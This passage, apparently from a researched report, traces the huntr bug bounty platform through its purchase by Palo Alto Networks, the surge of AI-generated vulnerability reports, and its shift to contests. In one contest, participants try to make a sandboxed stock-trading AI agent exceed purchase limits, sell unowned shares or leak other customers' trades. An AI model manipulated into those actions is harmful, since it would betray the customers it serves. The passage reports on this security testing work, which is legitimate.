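The 50.5% figure matters even without the comparison. McInerney said in the 2024 podcast that maintainers fixed "pretty much all" of the flaws, but the published reports do not support this. The missing fixes also limited what Sightline could offer, since customers had nothing to install for those flaws.

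### CVEs missing from the national database

Ayala and Garcia found that 44.4% of the CVE numbers given to AI and machine-learning flaws were missing from the NVD. In the older data from Ayala, Tung and Garcia, only 24 (1.5%) of 1,647 bounty reports with a CVE number were missing. Ayala and Garcia partly blamed the NVD, which had fallen behind in 2024 as the number of flaws grew.

huntr may have been responsible for some of the missing entries. A CNA can reserve a number for a flaw and publish the record later, and the NVD has nothing to list until it does. When Ayala, Tung and Garcia asked MITRE about 47 missing CVEs from their study, MITRE attributed 27 to CNAs that had not yet published the records. Nobody appears to have made the same check for the AI flaws.

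A missing NVD entry can leave people exposed because GitHub alerts projects when they depend on vulnerable software, and 99.3% of the entries in its advisory database refer to the NVD. Ayala, Tung and Garcia cited a critical flaw in dompdf, a tool that turns web pages into PDF files. The flaw's CVE number dated from October 2021, but two years later the record was still blank and GitHub had no alert. Of the 100 most popular projects they found using dompdf, 61 supported a vulnerable version.

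According to Nygate's profile at Palo Alto Networks, huntr has ranked among the ten largest contributors to the NVD since 2022. That could be true even if many entries are missing, because the ranking depends on how many records the NVD received.

### How much researchers earned

According to Protect AI's Sightline pages, more than 15,000 researchers and maintainers had earned over $500,000 in total for finding and fixing flaws, an average of about $33 each. Most members probably earned nothing. If one in 20 had earned a bounty, those members would have averaged about $670 each.

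This was a modest expense for Protect AI, which paid the bounties from its own capital. $500,000 is about 1.4% of the $35 million it raised in July 2023. Dehghanpisheh told SecurityWeek that the programme also brought in potential customers, and that "paying those bounties is cheaper than paying a salesperson".

Protect AI did not say whether the $500,000 total included payments from before the purchase, but it probably did. The 15,000 members included people who had joined huntr.dev, and the older payments were large enough to affect the total. Ayala, Tung and Garcia found an average bounty of about $55 for reporting a flaw and had collected 3,133 huntr reports from the two years to September 2023. At that average, the reports would have earned roughly $170,000. If the whole $500,000 was paid after the purchase, for 50 flaws a month until May 2024, the average would be more than $1,000 per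 flaw. That would be high for a platform that paid Peng Zhou $1,500 for a critical flaw.

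## Palo Alto Networks and the end of the open-source bounty, 2025 to 2026

Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI on 22 July 2025, almost two years after Protect AI announced its purchase of huntr.dev. The price was $634.5 million, made up of $607.4 million in cash and $27.1 million in share awards that replaced those held by Protect AI's staff. Palo Alto Networks counted another $79.4 million of these awards as pay for the staff's future work.

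Palo Alto Networks assigned $70 million of the price to Protect AI's technology in a preliminary estimate. It recorded $515.8 million, or 81%, as goodwill, the amount a buyer pays beyond the value of the assets it can identify. It attributed most of the goodwill to Protect AI's workforce and the expected benefits of combining the two companies' technology. It did not value huntr separately.

When it announced the completed deal, Palo Alto Networks (2025) said Protect AI's technology and staff would be central to Prisma AIRS, its platform for securing companies' AI systems. The platform scans models for hidden dangers, tests AI applications by attacking them (red teaming) and blocks attacks on systems in use. It also protects AI agents, programs in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks. Swanson became vice-president of product for Prisma AIRS. The announcement did not mention huntr.

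### huntr's place in Prisma AIRS

huntr does appear in the product's documentation. In Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats*, the company credits a community of more than 16,000 huntr researchers, along with the Hugging Face partnership, with finding the threats that Prisma AIRS looks for in models. Many of these, it says, would not normally appear in the NVD. A customer can scan its own models on its own premises, while a public database labels models on Hugging Face as safe, unsafe or suspicious. Anyone who disagrees with a label can dispute it.

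That is slightly more than the 15,000 members Protect AI had reported.

Palo Alto Networks' documentation covers threats to models. It does not mention the early warnings about flaws in open-source libraries and tools, which Protect AI had sold through a different product, Sightline. Palo Alto Networks therefore had an obvious use for huntr's model file reports, but a less obvious one for the open-source reports that had been huntr's main business.

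### When reports became cheap

Someone has to read every report submitted to a bug bounty, which is manageable as long as a plausible report takes some effort to write. By 2025 a language model could write one in minutes, whether or not the flaw it described was real.

BountyBench, a 2025 benchmark from Stanford researchers, tested how well AI agents could do bug bounty work. The researchers built its tasks from real bug bounty reports, including some from huntr. Stanford AIMS Lab links one task to a huntr report on zipp, a Python library for handling zip files, and another to a report on InvokeAI, an image-generation tool. It records that an agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at each.

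Agents had up to three attempts at each task. The best found only 5% of the flaws when they had to detect them. When agents already knew what the flaw was, the best scores were 67.5% for exploiting flaws and 90% for repairing them. These scores cover the whole test, and there is no separate score for the huntr flaws. A bounty hunter relying on one of these agents would usually have found nothing real to report, but people still submitted invalid reports.

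curl gave up first. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that junk reports had become so frequent during 2025 and early 2026 that the project shut its bounty down. It announced the decision in January, and the bounty ended on 1 February. The Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for flaws in widely used open-source software, paused in March. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Security Resources*, several other programmes stopped around the beginning of April because AI-generated reports had forced them to rethink how they worked.

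By then the reports had started to improve. curl began taking them through HackerOne again in March, without reviving the bounty, and Stenberg found that junk was no longer the problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, almost all written with some help from AI, and 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) also dates the improvement to a few months into the year.

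The agents had improved well beyond BountyBench's 5%. Twenty-one organisations reported about 1,500 high-severity and critical flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. The rise began in April, when Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model.

Maintainers' workload did not fall as reports improved. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) reported that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called the project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. In *Addressing AI-slop in security*, ppkarwasz, a maintainer of the widely used logging library Log4j, planned to spend no more than 20% of their Log4j time on such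 reports. Questionable ones might wait weeks or months.

### Apache stops accepting huntr reports

Log4j belongs to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports well over a hundred open-source projects, including the Tomcat web server and Airflow, a tool for scheduling data work. The foundation received 66 security reports in October 2025, 200 in February 2026 and 515 in April, according to its *Security Team* (2026), a collection of board minutes. The foundation took on part-time contractors, but open issues still rose from 268 at the start of December to 856 at the start of May.

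In April the Apache Software Foundation decided to stop accepting reports through huntr, which had been offering bounties for flaws in some Apache projects. The foundation's *huntr.com discontinued* gives the reasons. People who reported through huntr had never followed Apache's disclosure process, so its staff had looked at their reports only as a courtesy. Then "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". Most reports from all sources now involved a language model, but the ones from huntr seemed especially sloppy. huntr also lacked a good interface for Apache's software to manage the reports.

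The foundation said it had told huntr and received no response. huntr does not appear to have replied in public either.

Apache's complaint contrasts with the better reports other maintainers were seeing by April. Its own web server project was among those that told Stenberg they saw the same trend as curl. Money may explain the difference, since huntr was still paying for reports when curl was not. Apache suggested that hunters might also have moved to huntr as other bounties closed. It did not publish a count of huntr's reports or say how many were valid, so its complaint rests on the impressions of the people who read them.

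Flaws in Apache software could still appear on huntr despite the refusal, because huntr's staff could accept and publish a report when maintainers did not respond. Apache invited researchers who did not care about the bounty to check their report against the project's security rules and send it through the official channel, including the huntr report number.

### Seven weeks to clear the queue

Huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* announced that the platform would reopen as a competition site on 12 June 2026. According to its FAQ, which called the new version Huntr 2.0, the platform would take no new reports on open-source software after 30 June and would freeze the queue on 31 July. Staff would try to process as many of the waiting reports as possible. Any that remained would stay private and earn no bounty.

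At the average review time Ayala and Garcia had found, a researcher would have had to file by about 6 May to get a decision before the deadline. Someone who filed on 30 June had only 31 days. Some decisions were probably faster than average, but researchers who had filed before the announcement could still go unpaid. When huntr dropped general open-source software in 2023, it had allowed nearly four months.

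huntr told maintainers that it would keep the unprocessed reports private to protect their projects. Privacy does stop attackers from learning about a flaw by reading the report. It is less help against attackers who find the flaw independently, and Torvalds' complaint about duplicates suggests that this was becoming easier. Under the old rules, huntr would normally have published the report in the end, and users would at least have known about the danger. The FAQ did not explain whether researchers could now take unprocessed reports to the maintainers themselves.

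Maintainers and researchers would keep access to their old reports until 30 August, and huntr would not guarantee access after the end of October. This time huntr suggested an alternative, GitHub Security Advisories, which handles reports privately but does not replace the bounty. curl had tried GitHub for private reports earlier in the year but had gone back to HackerOne because GitHub was "not good enough".

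### Contests against AI agents

In a Huntr 2.0 contest, participants talk to an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed test environment with no real customers or money in it. They try to make the agent do something its rules forbid. Software checks whether they have succeeded, so they don't have to write a report or persuade a maintainer. Prizes depend on their ranking.

In Huntr's *Hack AskNova* contest (2026), which closed on 12 July, participants had to make a stock-trading assistant buy more shares than the customer's limit allowed, sell shares the customer did not own, or reveal another customer's trades. The first person to achieve each goal won $1,500, and the rest of the $15,000 in prizes went to people who completed all three goals soonest or succeeded with the shortest message.

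Huntr's *Spill the Toolbox* (2026) was a warm-up for the Black Hat conference in August and had no cash prize. *Inside Job* (2026) followed, with three agents that each contained something hidden. It offered another $15,000 in prize money and had a closing date of 14 September.

Huntr spread the $15,000 for its Inside Job contest more widely than the same sum for the earlier AskNova contest. Inside Job had 45 paid places instead of 16, and the most one person could win was $3,400 instead of $10,000. Huntr appears to have held no further contests by early December.

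The prizes in Huntr's two paid contests were small for the field. Gray Swan, another AI security company, relaunched its own contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for attacks on models from leading AI companies, according to Kahn's Fortune article *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). That is ten times what Huntr's two contests offered together.

All three Huntr contests required participants to type every attack by hand, and Huntr threatened to ban anyone who used automated tools. This would keep out the kind of mass submission that had overwhelmed maintainers, though it is hard to see how Huntr could catch someone who typed in a chatbot's ideas.

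The public benefits less from a contest than from a bounty. A valid report on MLflow could lead to a fix that protected all its users, but AskNova exists only for the contest. Anyone outside Palo Alto Networks benefits only if the company publishes what it learns or builds it into a product they use. Under Huntr's *Participation Terms*, participants assign their rights in a submission to Palo Alto Networks, which may use it in products and share it with anyone. Participants may use their own work for non-commercial research and teaching but may not disclose it to any third party, so researchers have little they can publish.

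### What survived

The programme for model file vulnerabilities stayed open. huntr said in its FAQ that it planned to turn the programme into contests eventually, but would give plenty of notice and process every pending report first. It made no such promise to researchers with reports in the open-source queue.

huntr's position as a CNA is less clear. RadicalNotion.AI's *What is the @huntr_ai CNA?* still listed it as active in early June 2026, with 758 CVE records since 2023. Of these, 705 came from the latest two years, or about 29 a month. That is well below the 50 distinct flaws a month that Protect AI had advertised in 2024, though not every flaw receives a CVE number. The site ranked huntr 45th of 370 CNAs by total records, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in Nygate's profile that it had been among the ten largest contributors to the NVD since 2022.

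Neither Palo Alto Networks nor the CVE Program appears to have announced what will happen to this role. Ayala and Garcia had found huntr CVE numbers missing from the NVD, and some of those records may stay blank if huntr stops this work and nobody takes it over.

### Relief for maintainers, or attacks for Prisma AIRS

huntr called relief for open-source maintainers "a major reason" for the change. Maintainers had complained about poor reports since the days of huntr.dev, and Apache had just refused to read any more of them. The change also spared huntr's own staff, who had to decide on reports that maintainers ignored.

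The relief may have been modest, however, because most of Apache's security reports evidently came from sources other than huntr. Apache stopped accepting huntr's reports in April and then received 739 security reports in May, 224 more than the month before.

There were also less drastic remedies. curl had stopped paying for reports but still accepted them privately. Apache was asking people who sent large batches of reports to pick out a few severe and convincing ones, so that it could judge the rest by those. It had also been scanning some of its own code with AI since early 2026, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*. huntr's staff could have checked every report before a maintainer saw it, although that would have cost Palo Alto Networks money.

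huntr said in the FAQ that it was joining Palo Alto Networks to help strengthen the defences built into Prisma AIRS, which protects AI agents. Neither company has said that it closed the open-source bounty for that purpose, but the inference is reasonable. Every successful attack in a contest gives Prisma AIRS engineers an example to test their defences against, and the terms let them use it.

Both explanations fit huntr's decision to keep the model file programme. Its staff review those reports, so the programme puts little strain on volunteers, and the findings go into the Prisma AIRS model scanner. The contests are better evidence for choosing between the explanations, because closing the bounty without replacing it would have relieved maintainers just as much.
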